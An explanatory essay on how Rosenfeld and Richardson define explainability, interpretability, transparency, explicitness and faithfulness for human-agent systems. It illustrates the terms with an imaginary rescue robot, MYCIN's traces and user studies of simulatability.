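# Defining explainability, interpretability, transparency, explicitness and faithfulness for learning agents that work with people

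## Why does working with a learning agent call for separate terms?

Explainability, interpretability, transparency, explicitness and faithfulness are terms for what a person can know about the decisions of a computer system that has learned from data. Writers on artificial intelligence often treat several of them as synonyms, and those who separate them disagree about how they differ. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, defined all five for human-agent systems, in which a person and a software agent or robot work on a task together. Their examples include personal assistants, recommendation and tutoring systems, service robots, chat bots and self-driving cars.

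In most of these systems, the person sees a decision and has to follow it, check it or overrule it. If a programmer wrote the decision rule by hand, somebody can look the rule up. A learning agent learns its rule from data, and often nobody has put that rule into a form a person can read.

### A rescue robot and its records

An imaginary robot enters a damaged building ahead of a rescue crew. At each doorway it takes three readings: heat (how many degrees warmer the warmest spot is than the rest of the room), sound (a score from 0 to 10 for tapping or voices) and collapse risk (an estimate in percent). It turns these into one word, "search" or "skip". A human teammate reads the word on a handheld screen and may overrule it.

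The rule that leads from the readings to the word came from records of earlier rescues, such as these:

| Earlier room | Heat | Sound | Collapse risk | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 °C | 5 | 15% | search |
| B | 0 °C | 1 | 20% | skip |
| C | 6 °C | 4 | 75% | skip |

Heat, sound and collapse risk are features, which are the fields of the input. Each row is a record, the set of values for one room. The last column holds the target, the answer the system should learn to give, which is "search" if a crew found somebody in the room and "skip" if it did not. A learning algorithm uses the records to adjust a function until its outputs match the targets as closely as possible. The resulting function is the learned model, which the robot uses in the next building. Rosenfeld and Richardson give a person's age, height and weight (35, 160, 70) as a sample record, and note that features can also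 be strings in a text or pixels in an image.

Suppose that the crew never entered Room C because the ceiling was coming down. Nobody found a survivor, so the target became "skip", and from enough rows like this one the algorithm will produce a model that returns "skip" for every unstable room, including any with survivors inside. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells a real case with the same problem. A model for predicting death from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. These patients had died less often because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away from them. Ordinary test scores are a poor safeguard because they only compare predictions with recorded answers, which contain the same pattern. In Lipton's view, people ask for interpretations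 when the training objective doesn't reflect the consequences of real use. He adds that if trust meant only confidence in a model's accuracy, a sufficiently accurate model would need no interpretation.

Rosenfeld and Richardson sort the need for an agent's explanations into three levels: not helpful, beneficial and critical. A robot under remote control doesn't need to give any, because the operator has already made the decision. They argue that an agent with full control doesn't need to either, if its reasons are obvious. They class both medical diagnosis and search and rescue as critical, because a person makes the final decision and somebody's life may depend on it.

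### One skipped room

At room 12, the robot reads 6 degrees of heat, a sound score of 4 and a collapse risk of 70 percent, and the screen shows "skip". The learned model is a neural network, a function with thousands of numerical weights. Suppose it returns "skip" whenever collapse risk is above 60 percent, whatever the other two readings are. The teammate wants to know why the screen shows "skip", and she might receive any of the following.

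| What the teammate receives | Does she understand it? | Is it true of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The network's complete list of weights | No | Yes |
| "No sign of a person in the room" | Yes | No |
| "Collapse risk is above 60 percent; heat and sound made no difference" | Yes | Yes |
| "Crew rules forbid entry to rooms this unstable" | Yes | It makes no claim about the model |

The manufacturer might also ship the network in a sealed unit and give her no description of it to understand or doubt.

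Her next move depends on which explanation she gets. After "no sign of a person" she walks on down the corridor. The line about collapse risk tells her that the network didn't use the heat and sound readings, so somebody may well be inside, and she can call for props and go in. The crew rule is a decent argument for staying out, but it would be equally decent if the network had relied on something irrelevant, such as the colour of the door. Rosenfeld and Richardson call this kind of argument a justification, meaning that it defends the decision but need not reflect how the agent reached it. In their terms, interpretability is the availability of a representation of the model's logic, explicitness is how readily the intended user understands that representation, and faithfulness is how closely it matches the model. Transparency requires both explicitness and faithfulness, and explainability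 concerns the understanding that the person ends up with.

The line about collapse risk in room 12 is a local interpretation because it covers one decision. A global interpretation, such as "skip above 60 percent collapse risk; below that, search if heat or sound is high," covers all of the model's decisions. The network contains no such sentence, so somebody has to produce it from outside. A post-hoc method does this after training and leaves the model unchanged. For example, somebody can feed the network several thousand sets of readings, record its answers, and fit a simpler model, called a surrogate model, that gives the same answers as often as possible. The surrogate could be a short rule list. The teammate reads the surrogate, but the network still makes the decisions, and the two may differ for some rooms.

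### What counts as an explanation

Whether any of these messages explains the decision depends on what an explanation is for. Rosenfeld and Richardson draw on four accounts. Gregor and Benbasat give the narrowest in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, a 1999 review of research on knowledge-based systems. In their account, an explanation states what words, actions or motives mean, in order to clear up a misunderstanding or settle a difference. Suppose the teammate takes "skip" to mean "empty", while the robot's designers meant "do not enter". A sentence defining the word removes the confusion without describing how the model works.

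In their review, Gregor and Benbasat concluded that explanations also matter when users want to learn or lack knowledge that the task requires, and that users won't use an explanation if getting it takes too much effort. They expected explanations with adequate supporting argument to be more persuasive and to lead to greater trust. In a rescue crew, the argument from crew rules could win the teammate's trust but leave her ignorant of how the model works.

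Roger Schank worked on artificial intelligence at Yale, though Rosenfeld and Richardson classify him under philosophy of science. He described explanation as a response to an anomaly, a situation that does not fit a person's internal picture of the world. The explanation restores the fit. The teammate expects a rescue robot to pick out warm rooms, so it is an anomaly when the screen shows "skip" for Room 12, which is warm. The line about collapse risk resolves the anomaly, but a false belief could too. *Creativity and Learning in a Case-Based Explainer* (Schank and Leake, 1989) observes that people often explain a new situation by remembering an old explanation and adapting it. If the last warm room the robot skipped contained a boiler, the teammate may assume that Room 12 does too and stop looking for the reason.

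For the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, an explanation always answers a why-question, spoken or implied, that sets what happened against what might have happened instead. Haynes (2000), in *Explanations of Information Systems*, applied this theory to software and repeats van Fraassen's example of somebody who asks why a light is on. One correct answer is that a person pressed the switch, another is that guests are due, and which of them explains anything depends on why the question came up. The alternatives that the asker has in mind form the contrast class, and for the robot a change of contrast class changes the answer:

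- Why "skip" for room 12 rather than "search"? Because collapse risk is above 60 percent.
- Why "skip" now, when the screen showed "search" an hour ago? Because an aftershock has pushed the risk reading up from 40 to 70 percent.
- Why "skip" rather than "send an engineer"? Because the training records contained only two targets.

The answer about targets concerns the data, so even an accurate description of the network would not include it. Rosenfeld and Richardson object that an explanation of van Fraassen's kind is useful only for showing why one possibility was preferable to the others. That seems a little harsh, since a teammate who knows which questions to ask can begin to predict what the robot will do on the next floor after hearing several such answers.

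The philosopher Peter Achinstein treated explanation as communication in which a sender gives a recipient the knowledge they requested. The explanation can be incomplete if the recipient does not need more. Rosenfeld and Richardson illustrate this with a neural network that scores how similar two pictures are. Most people cannot follow how the network calculates its score, but a user who sees both pictures can judge the similarity herself, and on Achinstein's account that can be a sufficient explanation. Similarly, if the teammate asks only whether room 12 was warm, the thermal image is a complete answer.

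This is the most permissive of the four accounts, and it is hard to reconcile with the definition Rosenfeld and Richardson adopt, that explainability is the user's ability to understand the agent's logic. A person who has compared two pictures herself has learned whether to believe the score, but she knows no more about the network's logic than before.

### The traces of MYCIN

Even before learned models, a true description of how a program reasoned was not always useful. MYCIN, built by Stanford researchers in the 1970s, used if-then rules from experts to advise physicians on treating infections. Because the rules were explicit, the program could show users a reasoning trace of the ones it was using. Rosenfeld and Richardson describe the first agent explanations as traces of this sort, raw logic for a technical reader, and judge them better suited to debugging than to other uses.

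MYCIN's explanations began as a tool for its designers, but the team had physicians in mind by 1973, so Rosenfeld and Richardson's general claim that early traces took only the designer into account is too strong for MYCIN. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by MYCIN's makers, describes how Edward Shortliffe first added a command, RULE, as a debugging aid that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At their weekly meetings, the team realised that an English version would give a physician a partial justification for the question on the screen, so they built a translator. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY, which a user could repeat to climb from the current question to the program's topmost goal, and added HOW, which led down the other branches. Physicians wanted explanations too. In a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations came out as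 the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

The traces did not work for everyone. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weak defences against infection. When the user types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. A second WHY leads to whether the patient has received corticosteroids, and a third to which organisms are causing the meningitis. These replies accurately describe the program's reasoning, but when Clancey built a tutoring system for medical students on top of these facilities, he was surprised at how little they could help a student.

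One of his examples is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but nobody had put that reason into the rule base, so no trace could show it. MYCIN also could not explain the order in which it considered its hypotheses, which was often just the order in which people had entered the rules. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, found a similar gap in a rule that pairs two antibiotics. The rule omits the fact that the drugs work better in combination, which an expert knows and a novice may need. They granted that MYCIN's answers accurately described part of its reasoning, but the answers did not vary with the aims or knowledge of the person asking.

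MYCIN was also an easy case because experts had supplied its rules, and the trace displayed the rules that the program actually ran. A trace of the rescue robot's network would be accurate, but it would be a long list of multiplications and additions that wouldn't help someone standing at a doorway.

### Lipton's complaint

By 2016, machine learning researchers were using the word "interpretability" for much of this, but Lipton complained that few of them had defined it. Papers claimed that some models were interpretable and others were not. He reasoned that either everybody agreed on the meaning and nobody had written it down, or the term was ill-defined and these claims had a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested that the term had "no formal technical meaning".

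Lipton found authors using "interpretability" both for transparency, meaning an understanding of how the model works, and for post-hoc explanation, which may be useful without revealing how the model works. The same decision can be interpretable in one sense but not the other. People readily give reasons for their decisions, which makes those decisions interpretable in the post-hoc sense, but the decisions aren't transparent because the workings of the brain stay hidden. Lipton focused mainly on supervised learning, in which a model learns from records with known targets, and left aside systems that learn by acting. Rosenfeld and Richardson quote his complaint as a reason to settle the definitions of these terms. Although their subject is agents, they also base their definitions on records and targets.

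If "interpretable" is left undefined, two engineers can disagree about whether the rescue robot's network is interpretable without either being wrong. One says it is because she has a rule list that imitates it well. The other says it isn't because no one can follow the weights. They mean different things by the word, so no test of the robot could settle their disagreement.

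## How did Rosenfeld and Richardson define the five terms?

Rosenfeld and Richardson treat explainability as the central term. They call it the oldest and most general of the five, and say that it expresses the designer's goal, which is for the user to understand the agent's logic. The other terms describe ways to reach that goal. A review of the field, *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (2020), credits them with a notation that links explainability to related terms.

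The notation and wording below come from the April 2019 preprint. Rosenfeld and Richardson published the journal version that November with the same abstract, then condensed the article for a conference in *Why, Who, What, When and How about Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2020). The conference version keeps the table of definitions, except the row for justification, and omits the formula.

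### The notation

| Symbol | Meaning | On the rescue robot |
|---|---|---|
| F, features | The fields of the input | Heat, sound, collapse risk |
| R, records | The collected items, each with a value for every feature | Rooms A, B and C, and all other earlier rooms |
| T, targets | The labels that the algorithm should learn to predict | "Search" and "skip" |
| L, algorithm | The algorithm that predicts T from the data | The decision tree or neural network, or the procedure that produces it |
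| I, interpretation | A function that takes F, R, T and L and returns a representation of L's logic | Whatever turns the model into lines on the handheld screen |
| E, explanation | The objective that the user understand L by means of I | The teammate's grasp of why the screen shows "skip" |

Lower-case letters stand for single members, so Room A is the record r = {7, 5, 15} with the target t = "search". Rosenfeld and Richardson write the training set as R × F. Strictly, that expression refers to pairs such as "Room A, heat", which are the cells of the table and not the numbers in them, but the intention is clear. They then define an explanation as:

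E = I(L(R × F, T))

In the formula, the records and targets go into L, the output of L goes into I, and the output of I is E. For the robot, L produces a model from earlier rescues, a tool turns the model into a few readable lines, and the teammate comes to understand the model by reading them.

### Two robots with the same display

Suppose the manufacturer sells two versions of the robot. In the cheaper one, the learned model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer:

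- Is collapse risk above 60 percent? If so, "skip".
- If not, is heat 5 degrees or more? If so, "search".
- If not, is the sound score 4 or more? If so, "search"; otherwise, "skip".

The more expensive version contains the neural network from room 12. An engineer has fitted a surrogate tree to the network's outputs, and the tree consists of the same three questions. When the collapse risk is above 60 percent, the network and the surrogate both return "skip". Below that, the network adds heat and sound, so two weak signs can be enough for "search". For room 15, which has 4 degrees of heat, a sound score of 3 and a collapse risk of 30 percent, the network returns "search" and the surrogate returns "skip". Suppose the two agree on 96 of every 100 rooms.

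Both handhelds display the same three lines, so any difference between the robots has to come from what lies behind the display.

Both robots are *interpretable*, because a representation of the model's logic is available for each. For the tree, the function I does little more than print the model. For the network, it is the engineer's whole procedure of collecting the network's answers and fitting a tree to them. Rosenfeld and Richardson's text adds that the representation is one "that can be understood". Under that wording, the network's list of weights would not count as an interpretation, not even a poor one. Since they go on to discuss interpretations that lack explicitness, the wording in their table, which has no such condition, works better.

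The three lines are a *global* interpretation, which accounts for all outcomes in T and uses all of L, R, F and T. A *local* interpretation uses L, F, a single record r and its outcome t. For room 12, it would be "collapse risk is 70 percent, which is above 60", because the tree stops at its first question. The network version could display the same sentence for that room, and it would be true.

*Explicitness* is the degree to which the output of I is "immediate and understandable", an idea they take from David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola. The robots are equally explicit because their displays are identical, but their readers differ. A firefighter who has trained with the robot understands the three lines at a glance, while a new volunteer may not know whether "5 degrees" refers to the temperature of the room or to a difference within it. Rosenfeld and Richardson expect two users to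 draw different explanations from the same interpretation, and they admit that this makes explicitness hard to quantify. They separate regular users, expert users and outside parties such as regulators, and say that the right amount of detail also depends on how long the reader will study it. A tree with a thousand questions could suit an accident investigator who has a week to study it, but not a teammate at a doorway.

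*Faithfulness*, which other writers call fidelity, compares the logic within I with that of L. The tree version is completely faithful because the lines on the display are the model. In the network version, the lines give the right answer for room 12, with the right reason, and the wrong answer for room 15. It is hard to say how faithful the lines are overall, because Rosenfeld and Richardson never define "logic". Agreement on 96 answers in 100 might be enough, or the engineer might also have to show that the network reaches its answers the way the surrogate does.

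They also mention *completeness*, a term other recent work uses for an interpretation's ability to describe all possible actions of L accurately. They find it so similar to faithfulness that they use only the latter term. But a single term doesn't distinguish gaps from errors, and a crew would want to know which its display has. Suppose the network's display had only the line "above 60 percent collapse risk, skip". That line is true of the network, but it doesn't cover the rooms below 60 percent, which the crew can enter most safely. The three-line display covers every room but is wrong about 4 in 100. Either display could be called "less than fully faithful".

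*Transparency*, written I ≃ L, combines explicitness with faithfulness. The tree robot is transparent to anyone who can follow three questions. Rosenfeld and Richardson would not call the network robot transparent, because they hold that a tool describing L from outside adds elements of interpretability but not transparency.

It is less clear how they would classify a robot with a perfect surrogate. Suppose the engineer improved hers until it matched the network on every possible set of readings, and people could still read it. The link between I and L would then be explicit and, at least as far as answers go, faithful. That would make the robot transparent by the table's definition, but not under the rule about outside tools. The symbol ≃ doesn't settle this, because it normally means a close likeness, while the text requires logic "identical to L". The table also describes transparency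 as a connection between I and L, whereas the text includes E.

The robots also differ in *explainability*. A teammate who understands the tree robot's display understands the robot itself, but the network robot's display gives her only a good imitation of the robot. Her predictions will be right for most rooms but wrong for room 15, and she can't tell in advance where they will fail. Rosenfeld and Richardson still count this as progress towards explainability. In their diagram, transparent models are one of six kinds of interpretation, and interpretability as a whole is a means to explainability.

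Rosenfeld and Richardson describe E inconsistently. In the table, they call it an objective. In the text, they first call it an aim, then something the user creates from her understanding of I, and finally they equate explainability with the understanding she has achieved. A robot whose display nobody on the crew understands would have an explanation if E is an aim, but not if E is an achievement. The second reading fits the paper better, because an achievement can differ from user to user, as they say E does.

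### Justification and fairness

Two more terms in the table do not require interpreting the model. One is justification, such as the crew rule about unstable rooms. Rosenfeld and Richardson take the idea from a 2017 survey by Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton, and they stress that a designer can supply justifications even for a system that is not interpretable. The manufacturer could therefore show that rule on the screen even if no one could interpret the network.

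Rosenfeld and Richardson write that a justification is "not necessarily faithful", so it can still be faithful. If the crew's own limit is 60 percent, for example, the crew rule matches the first question in the decision tree. The argument for staying out then also describes the model accurately, though a justification doesn't have to.

It is less clear where justification belongs. Rosenfeld and Richardson's definitions separate it from interpretation, but they later list visualisation tools among the sources of interpretations while saying that many of these tools mainly offer justification. They also treat justification as part of the goal of explicitness, just as they treat completeness as part of faithfulness. This does not fit their definition of explicitness, which is about how readily a user understands a representation of the model's logic. The crew rule may be easy to read, but it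 does not represent that logic. Rosenfeld and Richardson leave open whether justification is ever preferable to an interpretable model.

Justification can be useful for more than persuasion. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, generated justifications in ordinary language for people with no expertise in machine learning, focusing on domain knowledge and human reasoning. In a task-based experiment, the justifications significantly helped people correctly judge whether predictions were accurate, and people were also more satisfied with them. At a doorway, the teammate often cares more about whether "skip" is the right answer than about how the network arrived at it, and a good argument about the room can help her judge whether it is right.

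Fairness is the lack of bias in L for a field of importance, such as gender, age or ethnicity. It is a property of the model alone. Suppose the records had a fourth feature, whether the building was a care home, and the network returned "skip" for care homes more often than for other buildings with the same readings. The network would be biased whatever the display showed and whoever read it. The table assigns fairness to L. Rosenfeld and Richardson also once list "fair" among the qualities an interpretation can have, but assigning it to L makes more sense.

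Interpretations matter when somebody wants to check for bias. Rosenfeld and Richardson warn that tools which work separately from L cannot guarantee its fairness, which makes it difficult to check a system before it starts its task. For example, the surrogate tree has three questions, about collapse risk, heat and sound, but none about care homes, so an inspector who read only the surrogate would find nothing wrong.

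### Testing the formula

The definitions in the table mostly survive this treatment. The formula does worse.

Rosenfeld and Richardson use the letter L with two meanings. They introduce it as an algorithm "created from a set of training records", which describes a learned model, since the manufacturer had the learning algorithm before anyone collected a record. In their formula, however, L takes the training records and targets as input, as a learning algorithm does. The difference matters when someone asks for L's logic. The logic of a procedure that learns decision trees is roughly "find the question that best separates the rooms marked 'search' from those marked 'skip', and repeat". The logic of the resulting model is "skip above 60 percent". The teammate could learn nothing about room 12 from even a perfectly faithful account of the procedure.

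Rosenfeld and Richardson also use L when they discuss saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image most responsible for a classifier's output. In this case, L takes one region of a photograph, such as the part showing a car, and identifies what the region contains. They label the region r, although r elsewhere means a whole record.

The table lists four inputs to I (F, R, T and L), but the formula has only one, the result of applying L to the data. Although the algorithm learned from the data, a trained network does not normally store its records in a form that anyone can look up. A tool that receives only the network therefore cannot report that Room C was the earlier room most like room 12. Rosenfeld and Richardson count similar past cases as a source of interpretations, so R must be a separate input to I. The formula also has no input for the room in question, although their local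 version requires one.

The most serious problem is that the equals sign makes the explanation the same as the output of I. If the firefighter and the volunteer read the same three lines, they have the same explanation by definition, which contradicts the expectation that they will come away with different ones. The equals sign also makes explainability and interpretability the same, though the scheme was meant to distinguish them. Nor did the paper end the confusion between these words. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, who also write about human-agent teams, complain that researchers don't agree on what they mean.

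Rosenfeld and Richardson's definitions lack a variable for the user, although they devote a whole part of their paper to the target of the explanation. They agree there with Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), whose *Interpretable to Whom?* starts from an argument several researchers had made, that the useful question about a system is to whom it is interpretable, not whether it is. Tomsett and colleagues identify the roles that people and other agents can have in relation to a learning system, and explore how a role changes what its holder wants to achieve.

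The formula can be read more charitably as a rough sequence of steps, with an arrow in place of the equals sign. Data lead to a model, the model to an interpretation, and the interpretation to understanding. The formula is sound when read this way, and nothing in the table depends on a stricter reading.

### A restatement with separate types

A small repair is enough to turn the sketch into a usable formula. The restatement below is not Rosenfeld and Richardson's. It keeps their ideas but uses different symbols for the things that L and E run together:

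f = A(D)

Eᵤ = Uᵤ(I(f, D))

| Symbol | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| A, the learning algorithm | Training data D, meaning the records with their targets | A learned model, f |
| f, the learned model | The readings from one room | "Search" or "skip" |
| I, the interpretation function | The model f and the data D | A representation, such as the three lines |
| Uᵤ, the uptake of user u | A representation | What u takes from it, Eᵤ |

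For a local interpretation, I also needs the readings x from the room in question, which makes it I(f, D, x).

Explicitness concerns the step from the representation to Eᵤ, so it depends on u. The statement "the display is explicit" is incomplete unless it includes for whom. If the manufacturer switches the display from English to Spanish, explicitness rises for some of the crew and falls for others, though the network hasn't changed. A tester could measure explicitness without access to the network by asking people what they think the three lines mean.

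Faithfulness compares the output of I with f and does not involve the user. The three lines are no more faithful if the whole crew finds them convincing. Faithfulness can also change while the display stays the same. If the manufacturer retrains the network on another year of rescues, the data become D′ and the model becomes f′ = A(D′). The old three lines are still as easy to read, but they describe f, which the robot no longer uses.

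Transparency depends on u, I and f together. A decision tree with a thousand questions, printed in full, is faithful for every reader. It may be transparent to the investigator who has a week, but not to the teammate. Anyone who claims that a type of model is transparent in itself is therefore assuming a particular kind of reader, usually one with training and time.

The restatement also shows that Eᵤ can be false. The message "no sign of a person in the room" gives the teammate a clear but mistaken belief about the network, which is not an understanding of the agent's logic. So explainability, as Rosenfeld and Richardson define it, requires some faithfulness as well as some explicitness, which brings it close to transparency. They differ in degree, because transparency requires identical logic, whereas a teammate who has learned the surrogate understands the network well enough to predict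 most of its answers.

Justification takes as inputs the decision, the situation and any relevant rules or knowledge. It does not need f, so it does not fit the second line of the formula.

Uᵤ is still hard to specify. It changes as the teammate gains experience, so for some purposes she counts as a different user after a month with the robot. She also learns from watching the robot, which the formula leaves out. The notation shows where the definition depends on the user, but someone still has to test people to find out what they understand from a display.

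### Six sources of interpretations

Rosenfeld and Richardson list six ways to produce an interpretation. Transparent algorithms supply one directly, and feature analysis studies the inputs. The other four are post-hoc: model tools imitate the whole model, outcome tools account for a single result, visualisation tools draw a picture, and prototypes are similar examples from the records. The table's ratings follow their comparison, but the robot's messages are invented.

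| Source | What the teammate might see | Explicitness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent algorithm | The decision tree itself | High if the model is small | High |
| Feature analysis | "Collapse risk matters most, then heat" | High when combined with a transparent algorithm | High in that combination, potentially lower when separate from the model |
| Model tool | The surrogate tree | Very high, since designers can suit it to any user | Lower |
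| Outcome tool | "In this room, collapse risk decided the answer" | Very high, for the same reason | Lower |
| Visualisation | A bar for each reading, the longest for collapse risk | Low for most non-experts | Low |
| Prototypes | "Room C was most like this one" | Often higher than visualisation | No higher than visualisation |

Rosenfeld and Richardson used their own judgement to place the six sources on a chart after reading the literature. They ran no experiment to rank them, and they offer the chart "only as a guideline" because implementations vary so much. They acknowledge that no accepted measure of explicitness or faithfulness exists, even though the utility score they propose would need measures of both. They also call transparent algorithms the most explicit and faithful approach, but two pages later they write that surrogate trees and rules have the highest explicitness.

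Rosenfeld and Richardson list decision trees, rule lists, Bayesian models and logistic regression among the transparent algorithms. They regard all of these as faithful, because the interpretation comes directly from the model, but some are more explicit than others. A decision tree with thousands of rules is no longer explicit. Rule lists are easy to read one rule at a time, but when rules conflict, the designer has to order them and the reader has to keep that order in mind. A designer who takes this approach can use only transparent algorithms, which are often less accurate than neural networks.

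Rosenfeld and Richardson call feature analysis faithful because designers carry it out in conjunction with L. But the techniques they recommend most for explicitness are filters, which score each feature against the targets without using any particular model. They cite a project that used feature selection to cut nearly 200 features to 3 before training a neural network. This makes the network's input easier to understand, but doesn't show what the network does with the 3 remaining features. In the rescue records, a filter might rank heat first because crews found most survivors in warm rooms, even though heat made no difference to the network's answer in room 12.

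Their example of a model tool is a decision tree that Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton trained using a deep neural network. The tree did not perform as well as the network, but people could follow it. Rosenfeld and Richardson particularly value methods that identify which inputs would have to change to alter a result. For example, if a model classes a patient as at high risk of a heart attack, she could learn which of her measurements would have to change to put her in the low-risk class. In room 12, the crew could learn that the screen would have shown "search" at a collapse risk of 60 percent or less, so they would know how far props would have to lower the risk.

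Rosenfeld and Richardson rate visualisation low because many pictures mark the important part of an input without describing what the model does with it, and regular users often struggle to read them. They rate plots of how the average prediction changes with one feature much higher on both counts, and they consider displays of which neurons respond to an input more faithful than pictures that only highlight the input. The categories also overlap. For example, LIME, a widely used outcome tool, relies on feature analysis and presents its results visually.

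Prototypes show how much a rating can depend on the model behind the message. Nearest-neighbour methods, which Rosenfeld and Richardson class as potentially transparent, decide a new case by looking up the most similar old ones. Suppose a third version of the robot copied the target of the most similar earlier room. Room 12 has readings of 6, 4 and 70, and Room C had 6, 4 and 75, so the screen would show "skip". "Room C was most like this one" would be the complete and accurate reason. If the network robot gave the same reason, it would be describing a comparison that the network never made.

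## What makes an interpretation explicit?

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) wanted explanations to have three properties: explicitness, faithfulness and stability (similar inputs get similar explanations). They also called explicitness "intelligibility" and put it as a question: "Are the explanations immediate and understandable?"

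Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed measurements for faithfulness and stability, but for explicitness they only inspected examples from a task of recognising handwritten digits. Existing methods explained an answer by colouring the pixels that counted for or against it. Their own network, which they designed to produce explanations as part of its calculation, scored a handful of concepts it had learned. These concepts had no names, so they showed each one as a grid of the images that best represented it. Concept 3, they wrote, "seems to be associated with diagonal strokes", which are common in sevens. A concept's meaning is hardly immediate if the people who built the network have to guess it. Their definition of a self-explaining model doesn't resolve this, because it only requires the concepts to be interpretable and few in number, and leaves the choice of concepts to each application.

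Rosenfeld and Richardson adopted the phrase and added the intended user. They note that the same explanation may be extremely helpful to a system's developer but useless to a regular user. They also cite Tim Miller's observation that developers tend to produce explanations that suit software designers. But one of their charts plots types of algorithm by accuracy and explicitness without specifying the intended user.

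### Size, vocabulary and time

Someone who calls one interpretation more explicit than another may mean that it is shorter, that its terms are more familiar, or that it takes less time to read. A short interpretation can still fail on the other two counts. Suppose the rescue robot estimates collapse risk from how far the walls lean, and an engineer prints the decision tree in the units that the sensors record:

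- Tilt > 21 mrad: "skip".
- Otherwise, ΔT ≥ 5 K or SPL ≥ 48 dB: "search"; if neither, "skip".

A colleague writes out the same tree for the crew:

- If the chance of collapse is above 60 percent, the robot skips the room.
- If the room is safer than that, the robot searches it when one spot is at least 5 degrees warmer than the rest.
- It also searches a safer room when tapping or voices score 4 or more out of 10.
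- It skips a safer room that is neither warm nor noisy.

If 21 milliradians of tilt corresponds to a 60 percent risk, and 48 decibels to a sound score of 4, the two lists give the same result for every room. The first has half as many rules, so a formula that penalises rules would rate it higher, but the teammate can't use it. Her handheld shows percentages and scores, and she doesn't know whether 21 milliradians is a slight tilt or an alarming one. With the second list she can work out what the screen will show, though a structural engineer might well prefer the first.

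Reading time depends on the other two and on the reader. The situation also limits it, since the teammate may have only ten seconds at a doorway.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much different kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote rule lists by hand that recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and kept the 52 to 70 in each who passed a set of practice questions. The lists varied in length, in how often they repeated a term, and in how many new concepts they introduced. A concept was a combination of conditions that the list used more than once, sometimes under its own name.

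New concepts could add about 20 seconds to the time people took to answer, and extra length about 10. Repeated terms added a few seconds at most, and that effect was not statistically significant. People were also slower when a list named a concept and defined it on a separate line than when it kept the conditions inside a longer rule. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suggest that separate definitions may have made the list harder to scan.

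None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy before speed, so people probably took longer over hard lists instead of getting them wrong. A rescue crew doesn't always have that extra time. With a ten-second limit, people would start to make errors or guess on a list that takes 20 seconds longer to use.

### Predicting the model's answers

A tester can find out whether someone understands an interpretation by asking her to use it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines *simulatability* as how accurately a person can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. Lipton uses the same word for one of his levels of transparency.

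Two versions of the test are common, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) credits the distinction to Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal. In forward simulation, the teammate gets the four plain rules and the readings from a new room, and predicts what the screen will show. In counterfactual simulation, she first sees a decision and then predicts what would happen if the input changed. For example, she sees that the robot skipped room 12 at a collapse risk of 70 percent, and the tester asks what the robot would do if props lowered the risk to 50 percent. The room is 6 degrees warmer at one spot, so the right answer is "search". Lage and colleagues used both versions, and people were slower and less accurate on the counterfactual questions.

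People may predict an agent's behavior well without relying much on the interpretation. Most would guess that a rescue robot avoids unstable rooms, so a tester should also measure how well they predict without the rules. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses two phases, as earlier experiments did, to test whether explanations improve people's predictions. Some researchers replace the human subjects with language models because user studies are hard to scale. A designer learns little from this about whether a firefighter can follow the rules, especially since a language model can make its predictions without using the explanation.

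When an interpretation only imitates the model, a person can understand it fully and still predict the model's behavior wrongly. In room 15, the surrogate tree and the network disagree, so a teammate who reads the surrogate perfectly will predict "skip", and the tester will mark her wrong. She understood every line, so her mistake comes from the surrogate's lack of faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* repeats the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, in which the predictor must be a person or a language model acting as judge.

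The tester can distinguish explicitness from faithfulness by scoring the teammate's predictions twice. Agreement with the surrogate's outputs measures explicitness, and agreement with the network's outputs measures explicitness and faithfulness together. For the decision-tree robot, the two scores are always the same because the displayed rules are the model.

### The apartment experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants to test whether people who can predict what a model will do also know when to rely on it. They argue that researchers can't manipulate or measure interpretability directly. Researchers can only change things that may affect it, such as the number of features, and observe what people can then do.

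The participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York using a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some participants had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had a model with eight. Within each group, half could see the numbers inside the model (for example, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot), while the other half saw a black box.

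All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose the apartments so that the two models gave the same rounded price for nearly all of them, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation. In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

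People who could see the two-feature model were best at simulating it, meaning predicting its answers, as the researchers had expected. But in an analysis that was not planned in advance, people who could see all eight features and their weights did worst, behind even people who saw only a black box. The extra information was accurate, but it made the model harder to predict.

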